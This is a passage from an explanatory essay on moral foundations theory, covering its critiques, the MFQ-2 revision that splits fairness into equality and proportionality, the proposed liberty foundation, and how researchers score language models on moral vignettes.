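Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray reject the idea of separate foundations. They argue that people judge an act wrong when they perceive someone deliberately harming a vulnerable victim, and that apparent differences in foundations are differences in perceived harm. On this view, a conservative who condemns flag burning sees harm to the nation and to the soldiers who served it, while a liberal may see no harm to anyone. Liberals and conservatives would then share one moral sense but disagree about who is harmed.

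The theorists' standard counterexample is the harmless wrong. In the early 1990s, Haidt and two colleagues asked people about acts that injure nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, and many condemned them. Gray's side replies that people who condemn such acts do sense a victim, even when the story says there is none. Graham, Haidt and others argued for several foundations over one in a 2019 chapter of a book that Gray and Graham edited together.

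It is hard to see what finding would settle this argument, because "harm" can be defined broadly enough to cover nearly any concern. Voelkel and Brandt note that their own results could support the view that loyalty underlies all moral concerns, since people condemned the same harmful act more when the victim was on their side, though they don't endorse that view. If moral concerns can be redescribed in terms of loyalty as easily as harm, then redescribing them in terms of harm is weak evidence that harm underlies them all.

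### Does politics come first?

Moral foundations theory implies that moral intuitions come early and politics grows out of them. In a paper published online in 2016, Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and three colleagues tested this claim with Australian twins who had answered moral foundations items twice, about two years apart. If foundations are innate dispositions, people's scores should stay fairly stable, and identical twins should resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. The researchers found little stability and little sign of genetic influence in the moral foundations scores, while political attitudes held steady.

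Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal and recommended against drawing any conclusion from it. He published the review as *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably* (Haidt, 2016). He thought the design was right but the measurement was hopeless. In the first survey, the twins had answered only two items per foundation, and the theorists had dropped three of those ten items as too weak. To show how this damaged the measurement, he took 28,596 people who had answered a longer form and scored them in three ways.

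| Items per foundation | Average alpha | Average correlation with ideology (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the standard form) | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 4 (the short form) | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 2 (the twins' first form) | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Low reliability makes a score look less stable than the trait it measures. If two measurements have reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71, their scores will correlate at only √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61, even if the trait never changes. Smith's team had defended the two-item scores by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-item scores. Haidt pointed out that the four items included the two, and he got a correlation of 0.74 from columns of random digits scored in the same way. To illustrate the effect of low reliability, he imagined a mountain range photographed and also drawn by his eight-year-old, then photographed and drawn again two years later,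 with the mountains seeming to have moved only in the drawings.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, responded to the challenge with three data sets from two countries in which the same people had answered more than once. According to Penn State, Hatemi's university, the participants included more than a thousand people from the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians and several hundred Americans from the online labor market Mechanical Turk. Political ideology predicted later foundation scores two or three times better than foundation scores predicted later ideology, and ideology was the more stable of the two. Hatemi and colleagues report finding no support for the idea that poor measurement explained the earlier result.

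The ratio of two or three to one is weaker evidence than it sounds, however. Imagine that neither ideology nor foundations ever change and that neither influences the other, but that they correlate. A researcher predicts each one from the earlier scores on both. Because the earlier foundation score is noisy, ideology still carries some information about the person's true foundation score, so it appears to "predict" the later one. The same happens in reverse, but less, because ideology scales are less noisy. The ratio between the two apparent effects works out as

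(1 − reliability of the foundation score) / (1 − reliability of the ideology score)

With Haidt's 0.74 for the full questionnaire and an assumed 0.90 for ideology, the ratio is 0.26/0.10, or 2.6. A gap of the reported size could therefore appear without any causation, unless the analysis fully corrects for noise. The 2019 result undermines the strong version of the theory, in which foundations are stable and politics follows from them, but it doesn't establish that politics comes first.

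Haidt also disputed that a shift in someone's foundations must shift their politics. He argued that a person may grow more compassionate after traveling in a poor country and still vote as before, because party and ideology are social identities and tend to persist. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. In the same review he objected to describing any foundation as a fifth of the moral domain, since care and fairness support most of it "for just about everybody in the Western world". This differs from his 2007 paper with Graham, which described the domain in halves and fifths.

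### Black Americans

The samples behind the liberal–conservative difference were mostly white. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, a set of lecture notes on the questionnaire, quotes Don Davis and colleagues as saying that the theorists refined the items using a sample of visitors to their own website that was 87% white.

In 2016 Davis, Kenneth Rice and others published a test of moral foundations theory among Black Americans, and PsyPost reported their conclusion that parts of the theory need adjusting. In a sample that was 58% Black and 42% white, more conservative respondents in both groups scored higher on authority and purity, but the link was weaker among Black respondents. The result held in a second sample of 490 people, in which the researchers measured conservatism with four items instead of one.

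The questionnaire only partly passed tests of measurement invariance, so researchers can use it to compare correlations between Black and white Americans, but not averages. The weaker link with politics is therefore a legitimate finding, but a statement such as "Black Americans care more about purity than white Americans" would not be.

The link may be weaker among Black respondents because of how they understand the political labels. Stanford CDDRL's *'Black Conservatism' and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts* shows that familiarity with the terms "liberal" and "conservative" predicts which label Black Americans choose for themselves, but not which label white Americans choose. If some Black respondents call themselves conservative without meaning what pollsters mean by it, the correlation with any moral score will shrink. The four-item measure in the second sample should have reduced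 that problem, depending on what its items covered, but the link was still weaker. The null result that Kivikangas and colleagues found for Black and Hispanic respondents with little interest in politics also fits this explanation.

Davis and Rice still called the theory a useful framework and asked for wider samples. The theorists built the revised questionnaire using samples from 25 populations, partly in response to criticism of this kind.

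### How far apart people think the two sides are

Most people overestimate the difference between liberals and conservatives, whatever its true size. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit to fill in the questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. To keep the session short, each person got four of the six combinations of viewpoint and question format. The guesses could then be compared with the answers liberals and conservatives gave for themselves.

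Participants guessed the direction of the differences correctly but overestimated their size. Across this sample and a nationally representative one, liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 0.57 points per item on a six-point scale. Participants guessed that typical liberals and conservatives differed by 1.41 points, more than the 0.98 points that separated the most extreme liberals from the most extreme conservatives.

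The next figures come from the Project Implicit sample alone and are averages of the relevance and agreement items. A positive number means that conservatives scored higher, or that participants thought they would.

| Foundation | Actual gap | Gap between extremes | As liberals guessed it | As conservatives guessed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.52 | −0.66 |
| Fairness | −0.69 | −1.00 | −1.83 | −0.87 |
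| Loyalty | +0.30 | +0.43 | +1.10 | +0.50 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.33 | +1.66 | +1.58 |
| Purity | +1.05 | +1.44 | +1.93 | +1.75 |

Liberals' estimates were the least accurate, mostly because they underrated how much conservatives care about suffering and unfairness. Conservatives came close on care and fairness but thought the gap on authority was nearly twice its real size. Both groups also exaggerated their own side's leanings, with liberals thinking the typical liberal cared less about loyalty, authority and purity than liberals actually do, and conservatives underestimating other conservatives' care and fairness scores.

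A possible weakness is that the guesses all came from volunteers on one website. Graham and colleagues noted that conservatives who visit it may know more liberals than most conservatives do, which would make their guesses more accurate than those of conservatives in general. This could change the ranking of who guesses best, but it is unlikely to explain an exaggeration that appeared at every point on the political scale.

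### What would move a target

The stereotype study is the most directly relevant to steering a model to answer as a conservative would, because it shows why the target has to come from the answers of actual conservatives. Real answers put liberals and conservatives about 3.4 points apart on each foundation, on the 0-to-30 scale. A target based on what people expect a typical conservative to say would put them about 8.5 points apart. A model that has learned from what people write about one another may exaggerate the difference in the same way.

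The wording objection also affects the target scores. A conservative target for authority depends partly on which authorities conservatives picture when they read the items, and the right score for "respect liberal authorities" would be different. The group-morality objection affects the number of axes, because a profile without equality omits a concern on which liberals and conservatives plainly differ. The evidence from Black Americans affects whose average to use. A mostly white sample gives the wrong target for a Black conservative, and may give no usable target until the averages are comparable.

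Even within one population, there may not be a single conservative profile to steer a model toward. PsyPost's account of the Portuguese research describes two clusters of people on the right who agree on economics. One is religious, attached to tradition and high on moral concern generally, while the other is secular and low on moral concern. An average of the two would describe few people in either group.

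The arguments about authoritarianism and harm do not change the target. Even if authority scores reflect authoritarianism, or purity scores reflect perceived harm, conservatives' answers are still the same, and a model that reproduces them has met the target. But the scores would not support the claim that "the model now reasons from conservative moral values." The argument about whether politics comes first is also mainly about interpretation, but it matters in practice if foundation scores drift more than political attitudes do. A conservative average from 2009 may then no longer describe conservatives, so a target needs a date.

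## How fairness was split into equality and proportionality

People use the word "fair" for two demands that can conflict. Suppose two colleagues earn a joint bonus of $400 for a project on which one worked 30 hours and the other 10. Equality gives each of them $200, while proportionality gives $300 to the one who worked more and $100 to the other. The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a single fairness scale, so it cannot show which division a respondent would prefer. The MFQ-2 has separate scales for equality and proportionality.

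### Why the theorists separated the two

Proportionality has a long history in psychology. In the 1960s J. Stacy Adams and George Homans developed equity theory, which holds that people compare what they put in and get out with what others put in and get out. They feel fairly treated when the ratios match:

outcome A / input A = outcome B / input B

In the example, $300 for 30 hours and $100 for 10 hours both come to $10 an hour. Adams thought a mismatch would make people angry if they had received too little and guilty if they had received too much.

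The 2008 fairness scale leans toward equality. It includes items about rich and poor children's inheritances and about whether some people were treated differently from others. When the theorists validated the questionnaire in 2011, they compared the five moral foundations to continents and wrote that one might turn out to be, "like Eurasia, really two continents".

In his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt redefined fairness as proportionality, meaning that people get what they deserve. He traced much of the demand for equality to a hatred of domination, which he placed under a proposed liberty foundation. The 2023 revision, which he co-wrote, departs from this scheme, with a scale for equality but none for liberty.

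In 2011, Tage Rai and Alan Fiske had given a reason to keep both equality and proportionality, arguing that moral motives depend on the kind of relationship people have. Friends who take turns buying lunch expect an even balance, and the same motive covers equal treatment, equal say, equal opportunity, equal chances and identical shares. People who contribute different amounts to a joint venture expect rewards and punishments to match each person's costs, effort, merit or guilt. One person can hold both standards and apply them in different settings.

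Statistical evidence followed in 2019, when Peter Meindl, Ravi Iyer and Jesse Graham analyzed a wide range of justice motives and preferences about redistribution and found that beliefs in equality and proportionality were separable. Equality was associated with a focus on society's well-being, and proportionality with a focus on power in society. In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) randomly split a national sample of American adults into two halves of 1,499 and used the second to check results from the first. They found that "Equity" and "Proportionality" were both distinct from the five original foundations. Equity predicted political leaning in both halves, but proportionality did so in only one, so people may value proportionality whatever their politics.

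In equity theory, "equity" means proportionality, but Skurka and colleagues contrast the two. Atari and colleagues avoid the word because many people now use it to mean equal outcomes across groups.

Atari and colleagues accept Janoff-Bulman and Carnes's complaint about equality and argue that equality and proportionality each meet the theory's tests for a foundation. People apply both standards to disputes that don't involve them and react quickly and emotionally when someone violates them. Both appear in many cultures, in young children and, to some extent, in other primates. Most of this evidence comes from earlier research. The MFQ-2 studies mainly test the narrower question of whether people's answers to the two sets of items vary separately.

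### From 116 items to 36

Atari and colleagues wrote new items instead of editing the old ones. Mohammad Atari drafted 20 to 25 per foundation, the others added more, and they agreed on 116 over seven meetings. They then tested the items on people in successive sets of countries and shortened the list each time.

| Study | Date | Where | People | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
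| 1a | August 2020 | United States, India | 840 | 116 | 90 |
| 1b | September 2020 | United States, India, Iran | 971 | 90 | 71 |
| 1c | January 2021 | United States, Ecuador, China | 1,549 | 71 | 50 |
| 2 | May 2021 | 19 other countries | 3,902 | 50 | 36 |
| 3 | September 2021 | United States, India, Canada | 1,410 | 36 | 36 |

Together these make 25 populations. Atari and colleagues included Iran because the first questionnaire had worked especially badly there. They recruited about 205 people in each of the 19 countries of Study 2 and balanced the samples by age, gender and politics. Translators put the items into the local languages.

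They removed items that nearly everyone endorsed or rejected, items that repeated others, and items whose answers correlated poorly with answers to the rest of their scale. The last 14 items they removed were related to more than one foundation.

Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The relevance items were dropped because they made the scales less consistent and because some researchers had mistakenly used them without the agreement items. *Measuring morality* also supports dropping them, since models fit the first questionnaire much better when they allow for its two formats. Each score is the average of six items. The revised form has no attention checks, so the psychologists added three or four to each study.

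Many of the new items describe a feeling, such as being upset or happy, because the theory treats moral judgment as a quick emotional reaction. This partly answers the complaint that relevance ratings measure only people's theories about how they make moral judgments, but respondents still have to describe their feelings after the fact.

One equality item reads, "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." One proportionality item reads, "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." Four of the six equality items are about money. The other two are about giving everyone the same quantity of resources and about sharing a reward equally even if some people worked harder.

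The equality scale therefore measures support for equal outcomes, mostly economic ones. Atari and colleagues also include equal treatment in their definition of equality, but no item measures it. Rai and Fiske's equal say and equal opportunity are also missing. The original pool included a statement that everyone should have equal opportunities, which Americans in Study 1b rated 4.19 out of 5 on average. They gave only 2.43 to the statement that the world would be better if everyone earned the same. There was a good statistical reason to drop the item about opportunities, since an item that nearly everyone endorses does little to distinguish people. But someone who cares a great deal about equal rights and opportunities and very little about equal incomes will get a low equality score.

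The pool also had four items about giving more to people or areas in greater need. The psychologists had classified these under proportionality, and they removed all four in the first cut. In 1975, Morton Deutsch had treated need as a third principle of fair distribution, alongside equity and equality. The MFQ-2 has no item for the view that the poor should get more than an equal share.

### How well the new scales measure

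Psychologists judge a questionnaire's structure partly by fit, which is how closely a model with the proposed foundations reproduces the pattern in people's answers. One common measure, the comparative fit index, is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

For the MFQ-2, the index was 0.979 in a model that lets every item relate to every foundation. In a stricter model that assigns each item to only one foundation, as researchers do when scoring the questionnaire, it was 0.896 across the 19 countries of Study 2. In the separate analyses for each country in Atari and colleagues' supplement, the index ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates, and only the Emirates and New Zealand reached 0.90. Letting 21 pairs of similar items correlate beyond what their foundation explains raised the average from 0.86 to 0.89. Other measures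 of fit were mostly acceptable. Still, Atari and colleagues had criticized the first questionnaire for missing the conventional thresholds, and by this strict test the new one misses one of them in most countries.

Some items are also only loosely related to their scale. The item about being happy when people are recognized on their merits counts toward proportionality, but in the looser model, answers to it were more closely related to authority and care. The purity items about natural medicines, foul language and treating the body as a temple were also only loosely related to their scale.

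The revised questionnaire is more reliable than the original. Atari and colleagues prefer the statistic omega to the related Cronbach's alpha, which assumes that every item reflects the underlying concern equally well. Averaged over the 19 countries, omega ranged from 0.82 for purity to 0.90 for care. Alpha fell below the older standard of 0.70 for purity in seven countries and for proportionality in one. In Study 3, where people answered both questionnaires, alpha was 0.89 for the new care scale and 0.70 for the old one. It was 0.87 for equality and 0.78 for proportionality, compared with 0.67 for the old fairness scale. Alpha barely changed for loyalty and purity because the old scales were already consistent in that mostly American sample.

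Atari and colleagues tested whether national averages can be compared. They estimated how people with the same level of concern would answer each item in each country, then calculated what share of these estimates differed notably from the rest, with 25% as the limit.

| Scale | Share of expected answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
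| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Purity clearly fails, mostly because of answers in Argentina and Chile, and loyalty only just passes. The claim that Egyptians care more about purity than Argentinians therefore needs caution, even though their averages are far apart (4.19 and 2.60). The revision removed the item about God's approval, so an item that mentions God can't be the reason purity scores still correlated with religiosity at 0.72 in Study 3.

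Other researchers have since tested the six scales. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) supported the six-part structure. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) found adequate reliability in four studies.

It is less settled whether loyalty is a single foundation. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found separate loyalties to clan and to country in answers to the first questionnaire, using five studies with 11,496 people. When they tested the MFQ-2 in the United States and Britain in 2023, they also found its six foundations, but with loyalty divided between group and nation. The same division may also appear in the theorists' own data, where the three loyalty items about one's country are strongly related to the loyalty factor, while one about a sports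 team is hardly related to it. A patriot and someone devoted to a local community can therefore get the same average score on the six loyalty items.

Results from Ghana were less encouraging. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) reanalyzed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers there. The six-factor model had a fit index of 0.980, but a one-factor model reached 0.956, so a high index on its own is poor evidence for six foundations. Alpha was 0.58 for purity, 0.66 for proportionality and 0.67 for equality.

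### Whether people answer the two scales differently

Across the 19 countries, the correlation between equality and proportionality scores averaged 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. It was 0.02 in Study 3, where 82% of the participants were American. The correlation would be close to −1 if equality and proportionality were opposite ends of one attitude, and close to 1 if they were the same concern. Random noise in the scales cannot explain the low correlations, since correcting for it with the average omegas raises 0.21 only to about 0.24.

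Equality and proportionality also correlate differently with other measures. In Study 3, support for redistributing income correlated 0.56 with equality and −0.10 with proportionality. In Study 2, women scored higher on equality and men on proportionality. Political differences also run in opposite directions on the two scales. The average for proportionality was higher than the average for equality in all 19 countries, with gaps ranging from 0.57 points in Switzerland to 1.24 in Nigeria. This doesn't prove that people everywhere prefer merit to equality, because equal incomes for all is a more radical proposal than bigger raises for harder work.

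The lack of a clearly negative correlation is odd, though, because the two items quoted above conflict if taken literally. Hardworking people cannot end up with more money if everyone has the same income. Some respondents probably read the items as values rather than policies, and want both effort to count and smaller gaps between rich and poor. The questionnaire's format may also raise the correlation. A higher answer means more concern on all 36 items, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both scales.

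The size of this effect is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Let s be the share of the variation in each score that comes from this habit, and let ρ be the correlation between the two concerns themselves. The observed correlation is then

r = s + (1 − s)ρ

If s were 0.20 (an invented figure), the average correlation of 0.21 would correspond to a ρ of about 0.01, with about −0.30 for Belgium and 0.34 for the Emirates. There are signs that response habits matter. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six scales and Egypt the highest on five, and Zakharin and Bates included a general factor for the tendency to agree in their model of the first questionnaire. Equality and proportionality may therefore conflict more than the raw correlations suggest, though even −0.30 is far from making them opposites.

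Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality are more separate in societies that resemble the United States. They estimate a correlation of 0.40 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and the link between the two scales, but the standard error is 0.32, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Belgium and the Emirates, the two extremes for that link, have no score on the study's index of cultural distance.

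The evidence better supports calling the equality scale economic than calling it a general measure of egalitarianism. In Study 3, valuing social justice and equality as guiding principles correlated 0.51 with care but only 0.29 with equality. A preference for some groups to dominate others correlated −0.36 with care and −0.18 with equality. The care score may therefore be better than the equality score at identifying people who want to end discrimination between groups.

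### How the old scores relate to the new ones

Study 3 gave the same 1,410 people both questionnaires, so it also shows how well scores on one predict scores on the other.

| New scale | Old care | Old fairness | Old loyalty | Old authority | Old purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Equality | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Proportionality | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
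| Loyalty | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Authority | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Care has the same name in both versions, but the two scales correlate at only 0.57. Correcting for noise raises this to about 0.72, so the scales still share only about half of their variation. Much of the difference comes from the items. The new ones are all about compassion for people who are suffering or in need, while the old ones also covered cruelty, killing and hurting animals.

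The old fairness scale correlates 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality. The two new scales are almost unrelated in this sample, so their contributions can be added. Together they account for about 15% of the variation in the old fairness scores, or about a quarter after correcting for noise. The old scale is therefore not the sum of the two new ones. Proportionality correlates more strongly with the old authority scale (0.31) than with the old fairness scale.

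The theorists' first study, which correlated every item in the pool with the old scales, helps to explain this. Among Americans, old fairness scores correlated 0.45 with the item about the government helping unfortunate families, 0.46 with one about free basic services such as health care, and 0.42 with the one about equal opportunities. None of these three items was kept. Old fairness scores were almost uncorrelated with agreeing that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute (0.02) or that harder workers should have more money (0.00).

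In India, the items that ended up on the equality scale had an average correlation of 0.11 with the first questionnaire's fairness scale, and those on the proportionality scale 0.18, compared with 0.31 and 0.05 in the United States. A high score on the old scale thus suggests support for equality among Americans, but among Indians it suggests support for proportionality slightly more than for equality.

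This makes it hard to convert an old moral profile into a new one. Someone one standard deviation above average on old fairness would be expected to score 0.33 standard deviations above average on equality, with a typical error of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a guess made without the old score. The old fairness score helps even less in predicting proportionality, where the typical error is 0.98. The typical error for converting care scores is 0.82. Loyalty, authority and purity scores convert better, but a researcher who wants a group's MFQ-2 profile still needs the group's answers to the MFQ-2.

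Atari and colleagues also compared how well the two questionnaires predict other measures, including empathy, religiosity and political orientation. Across 30 outcomes, the MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variation on average and the MFQ-1 explained 30%. The MFQ-2 still explained more when they left out proportionality, so its advantage does not come just from having an extra scale.

The comparison somewhat favors the new questionnaire. The psychologists picked three outside measures for each of the six new foundations, and some closely resemble the new items. For example, one measures support for redistribution, which a scale about equal incomes is almost certain to predict better than the old fairness scale. The measures also came from the same people in the same sitting, and nearly all were questionnaire answers. The seven-point difference is good evidence that the MFQ-2 predicts answers to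 other questionnaires better, but little evidence that it predicts behavior better.

### Where proportionality belongs

Equality can replace fairness alongside care in the individualizing group, but proportionality is harder to classify. Rewarding merit recognizes what an individual has done, but rewarding contributors and punishing cheaters also helps groups cooperate.

Researchers differ on whether proportionality counts as binding. Wild and colleagues include it. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, a study of dishonesty between groups, follows earlier work in Italy and averages only loyalty, authority and purity for its binding score. The two binding scores therefore don't measure the same thing.

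Including proportionality in the binding score can affect results. In Study 2, the average of the loyalty, authority and purity scores is 3.87 for Kenya and 3.60 for Russia. With proportionality included, the averages are 3.85 and 3.77, and the gap shrinks from 0.27 to 0.08.

American data give some support to calling proportionality binding. Atari and colleagues drew a network of the foundations from the answers of 515 Americans, linking those whose scores rose and fell together once the others were held constant. An algorithm then grouped care and equality in one cluster and the other four foundations, including proportionality, in another. Proportionality's correlations with the old questionnaire are less definite. They fall between 0.20 and 0.31 for all five scales, which puts it between the two groups with a slight lean toward authority.

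Outside the United States, the two groups often merge. Atari and colleagues repeated the analysis in the 19 countries of Study 2 and found a single cluster in 16 of them. Ireland and New Zealand had the American pattern. Peru also had two clusters, but one contained equality and purity, and the other contained care and the remaining three foundations. In 14 countries, authority had the strongest links to the other foundations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that group concerns are separate from concern for individuals.

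The Ghanaian answers were similar. Wild and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.97 between the individualizing and binding groups, so the two were almost indistinguishable. Care was closely tied to the individualizing group but equality only weakly, so here equality fit poorly instead of proportionality.

These results are limited because each national network rests on only about 205 people. A habit of choosing high or low numbers would also push all six scales toward a single cluster, and that habit may well be stronger in some countries than in others. Even so, the two-group pattern comes mainly from English-speaking samples, and combining the six MFQ-2 scores into an individualizing and a binding score assumes that the pattern also holds for the respondents.

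## Liberty, the proposed foundation that the questionnaires leave out

The MFQ-2 has two scales for fairness but none for the conviction that people should be left alone. The theorists knew about this gap long before they wrote the revision. Econlib's *Haidt Responds* (2010) reproduces a comment in which Haidt explained that he and his colleagues had designed the theory to account for cultural differences, and soon noticed that it was missing something about liberty when they applied it to politics. He conceded that the theory served libertarians poorly, since they want the government to stay out of both markets and private life, and he invited readers to try some new items on YourMorals.org.

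### What libertarians care about

*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012), which Haidt co-wrote, reported results from the new items. The data came from 157,804 visitors to YourMorals.org who had grown up in the United States. Most large political surveys make people choose a point between liberal and conservative, but this site also offered the label "libertarian", and 11,994 people chose it. Visitors picked which surveys to take, so the samples differ in size, with 8,539 libertarians completing the original questionnaire and 525 answering the liberty items.

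The psychologists had written 11 liberty items in the style of the questionnaire. Answers to nine of them fell into two groups. Six items concern economic liberty, such as the right of successful business people to use their wealth however they like. The other three concern lifestyle liberty, such as being free to do what one wants while respecting others' equal freedom. The two groups correlated at only 0.27, so the psychologists scored them separately. The figures below are average answers per item, on a scale from 0 to 5.

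| Scale | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| Purity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 |
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |

Libertarians scored higher than liberals and conservatives on both measures of liberty, but their scores on the five original foundations alone make them look like people with little interest in morality. They scored about as low as liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, about as low as conservatives on fairness, and lower than both on care. Four in five of the libertarians were men, but the pattern was much the same among men and women separately.

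Iyer and colleagues proposed that the emotion behind the liberty scores is reactance, the angry resistance people feel when someone restricts their freedom or tells them what to do. Libertarians scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than liberals on a reactance scale, and 0.65 higher than conservatives. People with strong reactance may be drawn to libertarian ideas, but Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that libertarians' politics may also influence their answers.

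People who call themselves libertarian differ in their moral profiles. An algorithm sorted 3,094 people into three clusters by their seven scores, without using their politics. One cluster had high liberty scores and low scores on everything else, and 60% of its members called themselves libertarian. But the published percentages imply that only about half of all the libertarians were in that cluster. About 29% were in a cluster made up mostly of liberals, and 21% were in one where conservatives were the largest group.

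### Who the oppressor is

The theorists describe liberty as resentment of those who dominate other people and restrict their freedom. They add, in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard*, that hatred of bullies leads people to unite against an oppressor. The definition does not identify the oppressor, and people on the left and right have different ones in mind.

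In *Can't We All Disagree More Constructively?*, a chapter of *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt compares two political stories. In one, which the sociologist Christian Smith attributes to the academic left, people have struggled to escape unjust traditional societies and still have to end the exploitation that remains. In the other, which the psychologist Drew Westen found in Ronald Reagan's speeches, a huge federal bureaucracy has restricted the free market. Both stories appeal to liberty, but the threat to it comes from powerful groups in the first and from the government in the second.

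Haidt traces the split to the late nineteenth century. Some liberals came to see corporations and rich industrialists as the main threat to freedom and turned to the government for protection. Others continued to fear the government most, and Americans now call people with that view libertarians. One test item is about whether the government should do more for the common good even if that limits individual freedom and choice. Haidt thinks that someone who agrees is probably a liberal, while someone who disagrees could be a libertarian or a conservative.

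The philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty. Negative liberty is freedom from interference, while positive liberty, as Iyer and colleagues use the term, requires conditions such as education and health care that let people use their freedom. A tax that pays for schools reduces negative liberty and increases positive liberty. Both liberty scales measure freedom from interference, so the liberal sense of liberty, as freedom from domination by corporations or privileged groups, has no scale of its own.

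A single liberty score would therefore mislead. Liberals scored higher than conservatives on lifestyle liberty, but averaging the two scales gives 4.4 for libertarians, 3.7 for conservatives and 3.1 for liberals, which makes liberals appear to value liberty least.

The economic scale also probably measures more than a concern for liberty. Iyer and colleagues analyzed the answers of 374 people who had completed most of their moral scales and found four underlying factors. Economic liberty was related to the liberty factor at 0.57, but it had a slightly stronger, negative relation (−0.62) to a factor for concern about others, which also included care and fairness. A high score may partly reflect low concern for people in need, or simply conservative views on economics. The 2009 questionnaire studies had kept partisan topics out of the items to avoid this problem, and an item about the rights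 of the rich comes close to being partisan.

### Whether liberty qualifies

Graham and colleagues' 2013 paper sets out five criteria for a moral foundation. A foundation must be a concern that people commonly apply when they judge others' behavior, even when they have no stake in it. It must produce automatic feelings of approval or disapproval, and it must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that people are innately prepared to acquire it, and a sound evolutionary explanation for it must already exist.

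People clearly judge others on liberty, since they readily condemn a stranger for bullying someone else. The evidence that liberty triggers automatic feelings is weaker. Iyer and colleagues measured reactance, which sounds like a quick emotion, with a scale that asks people to describe themselves. Self-descriptions give little evidence of how fast the feeling comes.

Iyer and colleagues offer no evidence about cultural differences, because everyone in their analysis grew up in the United States. Trinity College Dublin's *The 'Braveheart effect'*, an article about how companies exploit the desire for freedom, reports that people in individualistic cultures such as Britain react more strongly to threats to their own freedom than to their group's, while the reverse is true in collectivist cultures such as China. This suggests that people in both kinds of culture care about liberty. It also suggests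 why that concern is hard to measure, since a Chinese respondent who would bitterly resent foreign rule could score low on items about personal choices.

The case for innate preparedness is the weakest, because correlations among adults can't show what people are born ready to learn. For equality and proportionality, Atari and colleagues could at least cite studies of young children and other primates.

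According to the Trinity article, Haidt's evolutionary explanation for liberty is that our ancestors lived in small groups with people who would dominate them if they could, and that natural selection favored those who responded with righteous anger. The authority foundation is also explained by hierarchy, but the averages above suggest that a high liberty score is not just a low authority score, because conservatives scored highest on authority and also far above liberals on economic liberty.

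Liberty is therefore a plausible candidate, though most of the evidence for it is American. Atari and colleagues do not argue that it fails the criteria. They left it out of the MFQ-2, they write, because there is no measure of it that is valid across cultures and researchers have not agreed that it is a foundation. They say the same of honor, honesty, ownership and efficiency. (Some papers on language models nevertheless credit the MFQ-2 with a liberty scale.)

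The lack of a measure is not, on its own, a strong reason to leave liberty out. Equality and proportionality also had no cross-cultural measure until the psychologists wrote one. They wrote all 116 items in their first pool for the six foundations they had already chosen, so their studies could not have found a separate concern with liberty. The lack of agreement among researchers is a better reason, given how little of the evidence comes from outside the United States.

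### How language models score on liberty

Researchers who want a liberty score from a language model need a different instrument. The best known is the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and three colleagues published in 2015. Respondents read short descriptions of someone's behavior and rate how wrong it is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The vignettes cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity (called sanctity) and liberty, and each is meant to describe a violation of only one foundation. In one liberty vignette, a man tells his fiancée that she has to join his political party. The set also includes harmless breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

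These vignettes avoid one weakness of the questionnaires, because respondents judge a particular act instead of reporting how much a principle matters to them. But the vignettes measure condemnation, and someone can condemn the man in the example without caring much about liberty in politics.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of the vignettes to 21 models from six companies. He compared their ratings with those of Clifford's American respondents, whom he describes as a nationally representative sample. He asked each question separately. For most models he averaged ten answers, and for the rest he averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each.

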